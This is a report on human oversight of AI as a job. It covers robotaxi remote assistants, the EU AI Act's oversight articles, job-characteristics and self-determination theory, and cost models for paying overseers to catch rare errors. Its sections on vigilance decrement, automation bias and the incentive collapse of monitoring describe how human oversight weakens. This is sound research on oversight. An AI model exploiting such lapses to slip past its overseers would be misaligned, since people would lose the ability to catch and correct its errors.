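# Autonomy, motivation and job satisfaction in human oversight of AI

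## What an oversight role is and why its quality as a job matters

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means assigning a person, the overseer, to monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce risk. Some overseers do this full-time, while others do it on top of their existing work, such as reading scans or teaching statistics. Researchers have mostly studied how well overseers catch the system's mistakes. In a smaller and newer body of work, researchers treat oversight as a job that can be absorbing or dull, and study how it affects the people who do it.

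Yu works in remote assistance at Pony.ai, a Chinese autonomous driving company whose robotaxis carry passengers with no safety operator on board. In KrASIA's *China's robotaxis are creating a new kind of desk job*, she recalls spending several hours at her screens while the cars' emergency systems pulled them to the side of the road. She checked that each car had stopped safely and called the passengers still inside. "It was tense and incredibly busy," she said. Remote assistants do not steer, brake or accelerate the cars.

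Most hours in such a job are presumably quieter. Trucking People (2026) advertised a comparable full-time job in Austin, Texas, with rotating shifts and pay of $24 to $25 an hour. The operator watches live camera feeds from autonomous vehicles, intervenes through a remote-command interface when necessary, and logs each intervention and observation as it happens. The operator also reviews finished trips for anomalies and joins sessions on the root causes of failures. An hour of this work probably involves a lot of watching, some typing and an occasional decision, in proportions that depend on how well the vehicles drive.

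The American robotaxi company Waymo also uses remote assistants, but their work is different. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control*, they do not continuously monitor any vehicle, but respond when the car's software sends a specific request for information. "Remote assistance" can therefore mean watching a feed or answering a queue of questions, and there is no reason to expect the two to feel alike.

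### Overseers and users

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight with two requirements that ordinary usage tends to leave out. First, oversight must be deliberate, which means an organization must designate the person, train them and give them a place in its structure. A passenger who happens to notice a robotaxi drifting out of its lane is useful but is not an overseer. Second, effective oversight must make harm from the system less likely and less severe, so a person who holds the role but changes nothing has not provided it.

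Their main example is an AI tool that scans head CTs for bleeding in the brain. The emergency clinician who looks at the regions the tool highlights and then decides on treatment is a user. A senior radiologist who audits the resulting diagnoses is an overseer, and so is the clinical safety officer who watches for drift, meaning a change in the tool's performance over time. One person can fill both roles. A frontline radiologist who overrides a false alarm and reports the pattern to the safety officer is both using and overseeing the tool. Many overseers are in this position, with nothing about oversight in their job title, so the effects of the oversight role are hard to separate from those of the rest of their work.

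### In the loop, on the loop, and reading the logs

People use "human in the loop" for almost any arrangement that involves a person. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose sorting these arrangements by what would happen if the person did nothing. Someone is in the loop (a "gate", in their shorthand) if the process cannot produce a decision without their contribution. An example is a judge who sees a software-generated risk score and must then rule on parole. Someone is on the loop (a "switch") if the system produces decisions by default and the person can prevent, change or override them, as when an operator watches a dashboard while warehouse robots pick items on their own.

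At level five of a well-known scale of automation, a computer carries out its suggestion only if a person approves. At level six, it gives the person a short time to object and then goes ahead. Although the levels are adjacent, Baum and Laux regard the move from one to the other as a change in kind. It also changes the person's job. If an approver stops paying attention and stops clicking, the work halts and someone will ask why, but when a person with a veto stops paying attention, there is no visible effect until an error gets through.

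Attentive overseers on the loop have a related difficulty. If they watch all day and rightly never intervene, the outputs are the same as if nobody had been watching. Baum and Laux argue that the watching still serves a purpose, because the overseer would have corrected a defective output. That seems right as a point about causation, but it may be little comfort to someone who wants to know at the end of a shift whether the day's work did any good.

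Oversight roles also differ in timing. In live review, which Baum and Laux call "synchronous", the overseer can stop an output before it takes effect. Live review can be slow, as when a week's decisions are held in a batch until someone has checked them. In later review ("asynchronous"), the overseer reads logs or audits after the fact and can change only how the system behaves in future. Baum and Laux add an anticipatory mode, in which a person sets limits on the system in advance and revises them based on how it behaves.

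One car can involve all of these. Baum and Laux imagine a vehicle that asks the driver to confirm each lane change, which puts the driver in the loop for lane changes. The car picks its own route unless the driver objects, so the driver is on the loop for routing. In an emergency it brakes faster than anyone could react, so people can control the braking only by adjusting its thresholds beforehand. A claim that a system "has a human in the loop" therefore means little unless it specifies which decision. For example, if a Waymo car cannot proceed until an assistant answers, that maneuver depends on the assistant, but if the car can work out the problem alone, the answer is closer to advice.

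The main practical advantage of later review is scale. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors who reviewed conversations between students and an AI learning assistant. The students produced 2,493 interactions in one lecture period, far more than the tutors could have followed live, so they reviewed only a selection. Faas and colleagues expect this kind of work to spread as companies deploy more AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little direction.

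Baum and Laux also argue, more contentiously, that oversight proper is always an on-the-loop role, because a person who must act for the process to run is part of it and lacks the distance to judge it. A clerk who has to click "approve" on every decision, and does so without reading, oversees nothing. Baum and Laux accept that one person may have to both take part in the process and oversee it, but they treat this as a design problem because it creates conflicts of interest and increases the risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. They also acknowledge that the on-the-loop role requires sustained vigilance without the engagement that comes from taking part. One likely result is what psychologists call the vigilance decrement, a fall in detection as a monitoring session goes on.

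### Autonomy, self-efficacy, engagement, motivation and satisfaction

Engineers use "autonomy" for a machine's independence, but here it means a worker's control over their work. Method autonomy is control over how to do the work, such as which camera feed to look at and how to investigate something odd. Timing autonomy is control over when to do it. Live monitoring leaves little timing autonomy because the timing of the work depends on the vehicles being monitored.

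Self-efficacy is a person's belief that they can do the task well. This belief can be too high or too low, and an overseer may feel sure of catching errors while missing most of them. Engagement means energy, dedication and absorption in one's work. Intrinsic motivation means doing a task because it is satisfying in itself, rather than for pay or under pressure. Job satisfaction is the broadest of these terms. It is the worker's overall evaluation of the job, including pay and conditions, so an employer can raise it without making the work more interesting. Economists use the term "compensating wage" for extra pay that makes a worker willing to accept an unpleasant feature of a job.

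Apart from autonomy, those terms describe the worker. To describe the job, oversight researchers have borrowed the SMART model from work psychology, which lists five characteristics of good work. Good work is stimulating, with some variety and meaning. It allows mastery, through clear goals, a clear role and feedback on performance. It is autonomous in the sense above. It is also relational, connecting the worker with colleagues and with the people the work affects, and its demands are tolerable.

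The tutors' experience shows that autonomy and mastery can differ within the same job, so it would be a mistake to treat them both as "morale." Each tutor had to comment on at least five conversations a week, but had a lot of freedom in how and when to do it. Faas and colleagues report consistently high ratings for autonomy, but mastery was low. The tutors did not know whether their comments had any effect on the assistant, and they were unsure what a good answer from it was supposed to look like. Eight people are too few for statistical analysis, but the pattern makes sense given these working conditions.

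A tutor in that position who enjoys teaching, likes the other tutors and thinks the pay is fair would report being satisfied with the job overall, but might also say they can't reliably spot a bad answer from the AI. An employer who ran only a satisfaction survey would miss that doubt. The tutor is hypothetical, because Faas and colleagues did not measure overall job satisfaction. Conversely, a radiologist could be confident of catching the tool's errors but find the work very boring.

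### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of the AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems used in critical areas of education, public administration, hiring, credit scoring and medicine, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025). The Act splits the duties between providers, who develop a system or put it on the market, and deployers, who use it.

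Providers come under Article 14. As the European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out, they must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. "As appropriate and proportionate," the overseer must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of the tendency toward automation bias;
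- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or halt it safely with a stop button or something similar.

Most of this is about information and controls. Only the item on automation bias concerns the overseer's state of mind, and awareness of a bias is a modest requirement.

Paragraph 5 of the same article is hard to reconcile with the claim that oversight is always on the loop. For remote biometric identification, a deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. Those two people are a gate on the deployer's action. Baum and Laux say they are not trying to explain the Act's own terms, so this does not refute them, but it means that a legally assigned overseer can be in the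 loop. Their distinction between gates and switches is useful whether or not oversight is always on the loop.

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*). The article does not define support. The word could be read to include a manageable workload or regular breaks, but the text does not require that reading, and the next paragraph leaves deployers free to organize their own resources. Employers must also tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace, but this duty protects workers who are subject to the system and does not cover the working conditions of those who oversee it.

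Neither article sets a standard for the quality of the overseer's job. A deployer could sit a competent, trained person with full authority to press the stop button alone in front of a quiet screen for a whole shift, and plausibly satisfy the wording of both. Article 26 leaves other labor law in force. Much may depend on how authorities test for compliance, since *How to Test for Compliance* envisages anything from simple checklists to expensive empirical studies of whether the oversight works. Authorities could use a checklist to confirm that the overseer had a stop button and a training certificate, but not that she was still paying attention in the seventh hour of her shift.

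These duties do not bind anyone yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Lawmakers gave the late arrival of technical standards as one reason. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI embedded in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Systems on the market before the rules apply are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. The Omnibus also softened a general duty on AI literacy, so that providers and deployers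 must now support the development of their staff's knowledge rather than ensure a sufficient level of it.

### The person and the safeguard

The law does not address the quality of oversight jobs. This omission matters because oversight may be unpleasant work, and unpleasant work may weaken the safeguard. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* that long periods of monitoring can make the role monotonous, stressful or detached from the overseer's core expertise. Any loss of autonomy, self-efficacy, engagement or satisfaction that the role causes is a harm to the overseer.

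*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) lists self-control as one of four conditions for effective oversight. Its example is a job watching an autonomous fleet that is so uneventful that a normal person cannot help letting their mind wander. Faas and colleagues, in the tutor study, go further and call poor work design "itself a failure mode of oversight."

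That is an empirical claim, and researchers can test it by comparing the harm a role does to the overseer with its detection rate, the share of the AI's errors that the overseer catches. The claim may well be false in some cases. Adding a compulsory second reviewer could catch more errors but make both reviewers' work duller, and an overseer whom the system rarely interrupts could be content but miss many errors. So researchers need to find out both how an oversight role affects the person who holds it and whether harm to that person also weakens the safeguard.

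## What work psychology predicts about overseeing AI

Psychologists developed theories of what makes ordinary work motivating decades before anyone had the job of overseeing an AI system. These theories still give fairly definite predictions for overseers, because oversight has some unusual features. A good AI system seldom errs, so its overseer seldom has anything to correct and often has nothing to show for watching well. She may also be held responsible for a system she can't really control.

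### The job characteristics model

The best-known theory of job design is the job characteristics model. *Motivation through the Design of Work* (Hackman and Oldham, 1976) tested it on 658 employees in 62 jobs at seven organizations.

In Hackman and Oldham's account, people keep themselves motivated when they learn that they personally have done well at a task they care about. Doing well feels good and doing badly doesn't, so they have a reason to try hard next time. For this to happen, workers must find the work meaningful, feel responsible for how it turns out, and know the results. Hackman and Oldham doubt that people who feel fully responsible for a meaningful task, but never find out how well they are doing it, will get much internal reward. They weren't writing about AI, but their description fits a conscientious overseer whose system rarely fails.

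In the model, five characteristics of the job produce these feelings:

- Skill variety is the range of activities and skills that the job calls for.
- Task identity is the degree to which the worker completes a whole piece of work with a visible outcome.
- Task significance is the job's effect on other people's lives or work.
- Autonomy is freedom in scheduling the work and choosing how to do it.
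- Feedback is clear information about performance that comes from doing the work itself.

The first three make the work meaningful, autonomy makes the worker feel responsible, and feedback gives her knowledge of the results. Hackman and Oldham combine them into a "motivating potential score":

score = (skill variety + task identity + task significance) ÷ 3 × autonomy × feedback

Workers rate each characteristic from 1 to 7, so the score can run from 1 to 343.

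Suppose a statistics tutor moves from teaching students to overseeing an AI system that teaches them. As a teacher she explains, marks and improvises, and she can usually see within minutes whether an explanation worked. As an overseer she reads conversations that have already ended, adds comments, and doesn't see what happens next. The students' learning still depends on the quality of the teaching, so the significance of the task is unchanged. Her ratings, which are invented, might look like this:

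| Characteristic | Teaching | Overseeing |
|---|---|---|
| Skill variety | 5 | 3 |
| Task identity | 6 | 3 |
| Task significance | 6 | 6 |
| Autonomy | 5 | 3 |
| Feedback | 5 | 2 |
| Motivating potential score | 142 | 24 |

For teaching, the first three ratings average about 5.7, and multiplying that by the ratings for autonomy and feedback, both 5, gives a score of about 142. For overseeing, the average is 4, autonomy is 3 and feedback is 2, which gives a score of 24, or 83 percent lower. The drop in feedback lowers the score most. Restoring feedback to 5 would raise the score to 60. Restoring autonomy to 5 would raise it only to 40, and restoring both skill variety and task identity would raise it only to 34. Persuading the tutor that her work matters even more would raise it only to 26, even if she rated its significance 7.

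The tutors Faas and colleagues followed rated their autonomy highly, so an autonomy rating of 3 is more realistic for someone watching a live feed than for those tutors.

The low feedback rating is harder to avoid. *The Job Diagnostic Survey* (Hackman and Oldham, 1974) describes the questionnaire that measures these characteristics. Workers rate feedback from the job itself separately from feedback from supervisors and colleagues, and only feedback from the job counts toward the score. An overseer gets it mainly when she catches an error, and even then she learns nothing about the errors she missed. In one item, workers say whether they often have "trouble figuring out whether I'm doing well or poorly." An honest overseer of a reliable system would probably have to say she does. Her supervisor can't easily help, because he doesn't know which errors got through either, unless someone checks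 the same outputs again.

When the results of oversight become visible, they are likely to be bad. An accident can expose a missed error, while a year without accidents could be due to a good overseer, a good system, or luck. Hackman and Oldham's measure of internal motivation covers both satisfaction at doing the job well and unhappiness at discovering that one has done it poorly. An overseer could feel a good deal of unhappiness about missed errors and very little satisfaction from good work.

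Moving to oversight work would probably bother some people more than others. In the 1976 data, the correlation between the score and internal motivation was .52 among the quarter of employees with the strongest desire for personal growth, and .27 among the quarter with the weakest. If that holds for oversight, a radiologist with a strong desire for growth would lose more motivation by moving to an auditing role than one with a weak desire for it. This would be a problem for employers, because the people with enough expertise to judge an AI system's output may often be the ones who most want to grow.

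### Adding instead of multiplying

The drop from 142 to 24 depends heavily on multiplication, and the evidence for multiplying is poor. Hackman and Oldham compared their formula with adding up the five ratings. Adding gave slightly higher correlations with internal motivation (.51 against .46), general satisfaction (.52 against .49) and satisfaction with opportunities for growth (.67 against .63). They considered the differences too small to matter, but even so, the more complicated formula predicted these outcomes no better than adding did.

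Later research mostly favored adding the scores for a job's characteristics over multiplying them. In *A review of research on the Job Characteristics Model*, Boonzaier, Ficker and Rust (2001) recommend adding, and report that Fried and Ferris pooled nearly 200 studies in 1987 and found that the simple sum predicted work outcomes better. Hinton and Biderman studied 195 managerial and non-managerial positions in 1995 and found no evidence for multiplying. One study of 94 nursing employees did favor multiplying as a way to detect differences in how people respond to their jobs, but a replication with 1,193 blue-collar workers in Ontario favored the sum.

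If the ratings are added, as advised, the tutor's total falls from 27 to 17, a drop of 37 percent. The method still predicts a worse job, but by a much smaller margin than multiplication does. Multiplication also makes feedback the clear thing to fix, whereas addition gives equal weight to task identity, which has fallen by the same three points. Letting the tutor follow a student's case through to the end would then help as much as telling her how accurate her comments were. Adding the ratings also means that one very low rating no longer ruins the score of an otherwise good job.

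The evidence for other parts of the model is mixed. In the 1976 data, all five job characteristics were about equally related to workers' feelings of responsibility, although in the theory only autonomy produces them. Boonzaier and colleagues also found little support for the claim that a job affects workers only through the three psychological states, and they seriously question the role of the desire for growth.

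The link between the job characteristics and how people feel about their work has held up well, but the link to how well they perform is weak. In Fried and Ferris's conservative estimates, feedback correlated .43 with general job satisfaction, while no characteristic correlated above .13 with job performance. Boonzaier and colleagues describe another review, which found that more complex jobs went with better performance in 11 field studies (a correlation of .30) but worse performance in three laboratory studies (−.26). The model therefore gives better grounds for predicting that an overseer will be dissatisfied than that they will perform badly.

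### Needs and volition

Self-determination theory holds that people in any job need autonomy, competence (the sense of being effective) and relatedness (the sense of connection with other people). As Faas and colleagues summarize the theory in their paper on designing oversight interfaces, people are more likely to be intrinsically motivated when their work meets these needs.

Autonomy means something different in self-determination theory than in the job characteristics model. Shirangi and Pittinsky (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Job Design*, point out that Hackman and Oldham were concerned with external freedom at work, whereas self-determination theorists mean acting with a sense of volition, so that one's actions feel like one's own and fit one's values. Someone overseeing AI can have one kind of autonomy without the other. A clinical safety officer who follows a fixed checklist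 has little discretion, but she may act with complete volition if she believes in the checklist and cares about the patients. A programmer who can choose how he reviews an AI agent's code might still feel that the company has pushed the job onto him.

Rare errors and invisible results mainly threaten competence, because it is hard to feel effective without seeing what your work achieves. Responsibility without control threatens volition. If the production schedule leaves an overseer no real choice but to approve outputs, she may not feel that the approvals are hers, even though her name is on them. Under the theory, oversight does not inherently harm relatedness. Two reviewers who argue over difficult cases might feel more connected than before, while someone who monitors alone would feel less so.

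Employers could therefore explain why the oversight matters and give overseers a say in how they do it, which might raise volition even where the timing has to stay rigid. The job characteristics score would mostly miss this benefit, since better reasons for the work would change the invented tutor's score only slightly, through task significance. This remedy would do little for competence, because a person can fully endorse a job and still not know whether she is good at it.

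Autonomy may also change as organizations get used to AI. Shirangi and Pittinsky propose that companies first automate routine tasks, then centralize decisions around their AI systems, which takes discretion away from workers. After that, some companies may stay centralized while others use AI to hand decisions back to local staff. An overseer's low autonomy might therefore be temporary. This is a theoretical framework, however, and it would be unwise to rely on it to tell people in dull monitoring jobs that their work will improve.

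### Where an overseer's confidence comes from

The psychologist Albert Bandura identified four sources of self-efficacy. The most powerful is mastery experience, meaning one's own record of succeeding at the task. People also gain confidence from watching others like them succeed and from encouragement. The fourth source is how they interpret their bodily and emotional states, which can lower confidence if, for example, they read a racing heart as a sign that they can't cope.

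Oversight interferes with the most powerful source. Suppose an AI system makes one error in every 500 outputs, and an overseer reads 500 outputs a week. In a working year of 50 weeks, she will come across about 50 errors. If she catches 40, her detection rate is 80 percent, but she knows only about those 40. If the system had made 100 errors and she had caught the same 40, her detection rate would be 40 percent, and she would not have noticed the difference.

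The remaining sources of confidence would then have too much influence. An overseer who works alone has no colleagues to watch, and one in a team may watch colleagues who are just as uninformed. Encouragement from a manager or a certificate from a training course could raise her confidence without making her better at detecting problems. She might take a calm shift as evidence of mastery, and boredom or tiredness as evidence that she is not suited to the job.

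Bandura's account suggests that an overseer's confidence will be only weakly related to her performance, though it doesn't settle whether she will be too confident or too doubtful. An overconfident overseer may not check the AI's work carefully enough, while a doubtful one may defer to the AI even when she is right. The second possibility fits the tutors who were unsure what a good answer from their AI assistant looked like.

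Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian (2026), in *AI in the Workplace*, cite research by Hemmer and colleagues in which people's self-efficacy rose when an AI system delegated tasks to them, which in turn made them more satisfied with the task. A delegated task gives a person something to finish, so an overseer whose system hands her specific cases to decide may gain more confidence than one who monitors everything but rarely makes a decision.

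### Workload, colleagues and the people affected

The theories so far barely address an overseer who has too much to do. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Design Work to Prevent Burnout* notes that Hackman and Oldham's 1976 model does not cover the demands that drive burnout, such as workload. The SMART model adds them under its fifth characteristic, tolerable work, which *The SMART model of work design* defines as low levels of overload, work-home conflict and role conflict. The model also counts problem-solving as part of stimulating work, and contact with the people who benefit from the work as part of relational work.

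Rare errors make the work less stimulating, because the overseer processes a lot of information but seldom solves a problem. Overseers also have less mastery when they can't see the results of their work. Both points agree with Hackman and Oldham's older model, but SMART also distinguishes between jobs that score equally low on that model. For example, a remote assistant who phones stranded passengers has contact with the people she is helping, while an auditor reading anonymized logs may have none, although both could rate the significance of their work at 6.

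Colleagues matter more than a formula that leaves them out would suggest. Humphrey, Nahrgang and Morgeson pooled studies of work design in *Integrating motivational, social, and contextual work design features* and found that social characteristics explained 17 percent of the variation in job satisfaction beyond what motivational characteristics such as autonomy explained. They also explained a further 24 percent of the variation in people's intentions to quit, but only 9 percent in subjective measures of performance. PLANSPONSOR, a trade publication, quotes researchers who rank autonomy and social support as the two best predictors of satisfaction and add that more autonomy can require higher pay and more training, while more social support does not. In live monitoring, where the system sets the pace, social support may be much easier to provide than autonomy.

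The demands on an overseer can become intolerable in different ways. She might have nothing to do for six hours and then face ten alarms at once, or the AI system might take all the easy cases and leave her a steady run of hard ones. Ghosh and colleagues describe research by Waardenburg on a customer service operation that automated its simple requests. Employees found more meaning in the emotional support they gave, but they missed the easy tasks that had let them catch their breath, and they found the remaining work psychologically heavy. The same could happen to remote assistants who are contacted only when a vehicle can't work out how to proceed. Their work would score well on variety and problem-solving but might still exhaust them.

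Role conflict is a more specific danger for people who oversee a system they also use. Sterz and colleagues imagine a hiring manager who must invite only the best candidates and also guard against unfairness in the AI system that ranks them. If the only way to correct the unfairness is to invite candidates who look weaker on paper, the manager cannot fully satisfy both duties. More feedback would not help much to resolve this conflict, and more autonomy would only let the manager choose which duty to neglect.

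### Taking the blame

In ordinary jobs, people usually feel responsible because they had some freedom to decide. An organization can make someone responsible for an AI system without giving her that freedom, simply by naming her as its overseer. Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies the social effects of automation, calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone." A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, the human operator nearest to an automated system takes the blame when it fails, even if she had little control over what happened, and this protects the system and the organization behind it.

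For example, an overseer might have two seconds to veto an AI system's decision, on a screen that doesn't show why the system made it. People will probably praise the system if the decision turns out well, but if it turns out badly, investigators can truthfully report that a trained person was watching and didn't press the button. Hackman and Oldham's questionnaire has a single item on whether workers feel they should personally take the credit or blame for their results, which makes sense for jobs where workers can get either. An overseer in a moral crumple zone gets only the blame. This should reduce both her volition and her self-efficacy, and it gives her a motive to protect herself, perhaps by overriding too often or by documenting everything instead of watching.

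Sterz and colleagues give a reason for thinking that such blame is misplaced. They argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

- Causal power means that she can actually change what the system does or what follows from it. A broken stop button is a "pseudo-option" and doesn't count.
- Epistemic access means that she knows enough about the situation to recognize a risk and choose an action that would reduce it.
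- Self-control means that she can decide on an action and follow through, which requires her to be attentive and in a fit state.
- Fitting intentions means that she wants to reduce the risk, while giving suitable weight to other people's interests.

The argument is that a person can reliably avert a harm only if some action would avert it and she knows which action that is, can perform it, and wants to. If any of these conditions is missing, she can avert the harm only by luck. Sterz and colleagues treat the effectiveness of oversight as a matter of degree, so a factory robot and a university admissions system may require different amounts of knowledge and control.

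They argue that the first three conditions are also what make a person morally responsible. So someone who has no causal power, or no way of knowing that anything was wrong, cannot oversee effectively and should not be blamed for failures. Keeping her in the role gives the organization someone to blame without providing a safeguard. The two-second veto is an example, because time pressure can take away both the overseer's knowledge and her power to act, even though the button works.

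Accountability can also backfire when the overseer does have power. Sterz and colleagues suggest that having to explain one's conduct may make a person more attentive. But having to file a report on every override may discourage an overseer from making the overrides she was appointed to make. If she doubts that she could justify one on paper, she may let through an output she believes is wrong.

### Does a worse job mean worse oversight?

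Sterz and colleagues say that good job design and motivation make oversight more effective by helping with epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions, though not with causal power. They also warn that people in badly designed jobs may stop trying to understand what the system is doing, or may override its outputs just to feel needed. Bad job design could therefore harm people other than the overseer.

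This argument is weakest on fitting intentions, because an overseer can intend to reduce risk without enjoying the work. One radiologist may audit scans carefully because she thinks she owes it to the patients, and another because the job pays well and he wants to keep it. Sterz and colleagues themselves count conscientiousness, the trait of being self-disciplined and orderly, among the things that support effectiveness. An employer who hires conscientious people and pays them properly might get fitting intentions from overseers who find the job tedious.

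Duty and pay help less with the other conditions, which even a happy overseer may fail to meet. A devoted overseer who never learns which errors she missed still doesn't know what to look for. Research on vigilance shows that sincerely intending to concentrate doesn't guarantee that she will during long monitoring sessions. Sterz and colleagues add that when a system is very reliable, it can even be rational to attend to other tasks. If nothing bad happens for a while, this habit becomes what psychologists call "learned carelessness."

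Job satisfaction is moderately related to job performance. Across 312 samples covering 54,471 people, the average correlation between the two is .18, or .30 after correction for imprecise measurement. If both follow a bell curve, a correlation of .30 means that about 60 percent of workers with above-average satisfaction also perform above average, compared with 50 percent by chance. In a later analysis of 123 samples, the correlation is .34. *The Link between Work Engagement and Job Performance* (2023) reports a similar correlation between engagement and performance, .37 across 166 samples.

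The corrected correlation between satisfaction and performance varies considerably between jobs. It is .52 in highly complex jobs, although that figure rests on only 24 samples, and .29 in jobs of medium or low complexity. The correlation also tends to be weaker in jobs whose constraints leave workers little freedom. A monotonous monitoring job with rigid procedures is likely to make people dissatisfied, but their dissatisfaction seems to matter less for performance than it would in a more complex job with more freedom. The worry that dissatisfaction will make oversight worse applies more to a senior specialist who investigates unusual failures and decides for herself how to do it.

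These figures may also not transfer to oversight. In most of the samples, performance meant a supervisor's rating. A supervisor can see whether an overseer is punctual, polite and quick to answer an alarm, but usually can't see the errors the overseer missed, so a good rating is weak evidence of a high detection rate. Part of the correlation may also arise because doing well makes people satisfied, but this requires them to know they did well, and many overseers don't. There is also evidence that satisfaction affects performance. ScienceForWork's *Job Satisfaction and Job Performance*, summarizing a study of work attitudes, concludes that positive attitudes do seem to improve performance, but notes that the study left out attitudes to such things as one's boss and team.

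Overall satisfaction may be the wrong measure. Ghosh and colleagues divide it into decency, which covers matters like pay, hours and security, and meaningfulness. In their interviews with 24 workers, those in IT and healthcare expected AI to improve their hours but lower the social standing of their work. Similarly, an oversight job could become more decent but less meaningful while its overall satisfaction rating hardly changes.

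Poor job design can weaken oversight regardless of its effect on satisfaction. The lack of feedback makes the tutor in the example less motivated, and it also keeps her from learning what the AI system gets wrong. A raise might make her happier and more willing to stay, but she still would not know which bad answers she had missed. If her university showed her those answers every week, she would probably catch more of the later ones, though she might not enjoy it.

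## The economics of paying people to watch for rare errors

An employer who hires an overseer is paying for protection against an AI system's mistakes. Whether the protection is worth the price depends on how many mistakes the system makes, how much they cost, and how many the overseer catches. How she experiences the job can affect both the price and the number of mistakes she catches.

### When oversight pays

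In a simple model, the monthly benefit of oversight is

benefit = N × p × L × d

where N is the number of outputs, p is the error rate (the share of outputs that are faulty), L is the loss from each missed error, and d is the detection rate. The monthly cost is

cost = W + C + T

where W is the ordinary wage, C is the compensating wage for dull or stressful work, and T is the cost of turnover, meaning recruitment and training when overseers leave. The model ignores false alarms and assumes that fixing a caught error costs nothing.

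The harm the role does to overseers affects the employer's finances only through C, T and d. An overseer who hates the job but has no better offer may stay without extra pay, and she then bears that harm herself.

In an invented example, a system produces 10,000 outputs a month, 1 percent of them are faulty, and each missed error costs $500. One overseer spends about a minute on each output, or 167 hours a month, which is roughly full-time work. She costs $5,600 a month in ordinary wages and $1,000 in compensating wages. Replacing an overseer costs $9,000 and overseers stay for 15 months on average, so turnover adds $600 a month, bringing the total to $7,200.

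| System | Errors a month | Net gain at 80% detection | Net gain at 50% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% faulty, $500 per error | 100 | $32,800 | $17,800 |
| 0.1% faulty, $500 per error | 10 | −$3,200 | −$4,700 |
| 0.1% faulty, one error in 1,000 costs $1 million | 10 | $4,800 | $300 |

At a 1 percent error rate, either overseer is well worth hiring. The better one saves $15,000 a month more than the other, over twice her total cost. If boredom accounts for the difference, the employer has a strong financial reason to reduce it.

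At an error rate of 0.1 percent, the ten errors cost only $5,000 in total, so even an overseer who caught all of them would not earn back her $7,200. Oversight now pays only if the average loss per error is above $900 at 80 percent detection, or $1,440 at 50 percent. A few very large losses can raise the average that far. In the last row of the table, one error in 1,000 costs $1 million and the others cost $500, so the average is about $1,500.

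That may describe many oversight jobs. With ten errors a month, a million-dollar error occurs about once every eight years, so an overseer who stays for 15 months has roughly one chance in seven of facing one. In months without one, the company spends $7,200 to save at most $5,000, and a manager who cut the job would probably look right for years. The case for keeping the job depends on the one-in-1,000 figure, which nobody can estimate well from experience, and on the overseer being as good at catching disasters as small mistakes.

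The company may also count only its own losses. If customers bear $400 of each $500 loss, an overseer who catches 50 percent of errors saves the company $5,000 a month at the 1 percent error rate. That is less than she costs, so the company would be better off without her, even though she saves the company and its customers a total of $25,000. Legal liability, or a legal duty to provide oversight, can narrow that gap.

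Raising the detection rate by adding staff time is expensive. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) assumes diminishing returns to checking, which seems realistic. Suppose one minute per output catches half the errors, and each further minute catches half of those that remain. Catching 80 percent then takes about 2.3 minutes per output and costs $9,500 a month more in staff than catching 50 percent. At a 1 percent error rate, the extra catches save $15,000, so the added checking is worth the cost. At 0.1 percent, they save $1,500, or $4,500 with the occasional million-dollar error, so the company would rationally settle for catching 50 percent.

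### Paying for attention

A company that pays by the hour gets the overseer's presence whether or not she concentrates. Suppose that concentrating on an item costs her k, in effort and tedium expressed as money, and raises her chance of catching an error by D. The company pays a bonus b for each error she catches. An item is faulty with probability p, so concentrating on it earns her an expected p × D × b. It is worth her while only if

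p × D × b ≥ k, which means b ≥ k ÷ (p × D)

If k is $0.10 and D is 0.5, the bonus must be at least $20 at a 1 percent error rate. At 0.1 percent it must be at least $200, because she has to check ten times as many items to find an error.

The total bill does not rise in the same way. If an inattentive overseer catches nothing, an attentive one catches 50 errors a month at the higher error rate and earns 50 bonuses of $20. At the lower rate she catches five and earns five bonuses of $200. Both come to $1,000, which equals the compensating wage in the example for the effort of concentrating on 10,000 items. The company could pay her that $1,000 as a flat supplement, but she would receive it even if she approved everything unread.

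Bonuses for caught errors have other problems. With only about five catches a month, her bonus might be $400 one month and $1,600 the next, and an overseer who dislikes risk would want more than $200 per catch to accept that variation. Someone also has to confirm that each reported error is real. And an overseer who notices that the system always misreads one kind of invoice could lose income by reporting the pattern, because the developers might fix it.

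Concentrating also isn't worth it for anyone when the error rate is below 0.04 percent, unless some errors are much more expensive. At 0.04 percent, the minimum bonus is $500, the same as the loss it prevents, and at lower rates her effort costs more than it saves.

### The human-AI contracting paradox

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School describe a related problem that they call the "human-AI contracting paradox." *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, from the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, reports their finding that the pay needed for consistent oversight rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable. A company may therefore delay adopting better AI, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable system because it keeps people more engaged. It may do so even when people and AI working together would produce the best results.

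Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general version of Bastani and Cachon's result. In their model, pay depends on whether the finished outputs are correct. If pay is linear in the number of correct outputs and the worker is risk-neutral, the expected payment per task must be at least a constant divided by p.

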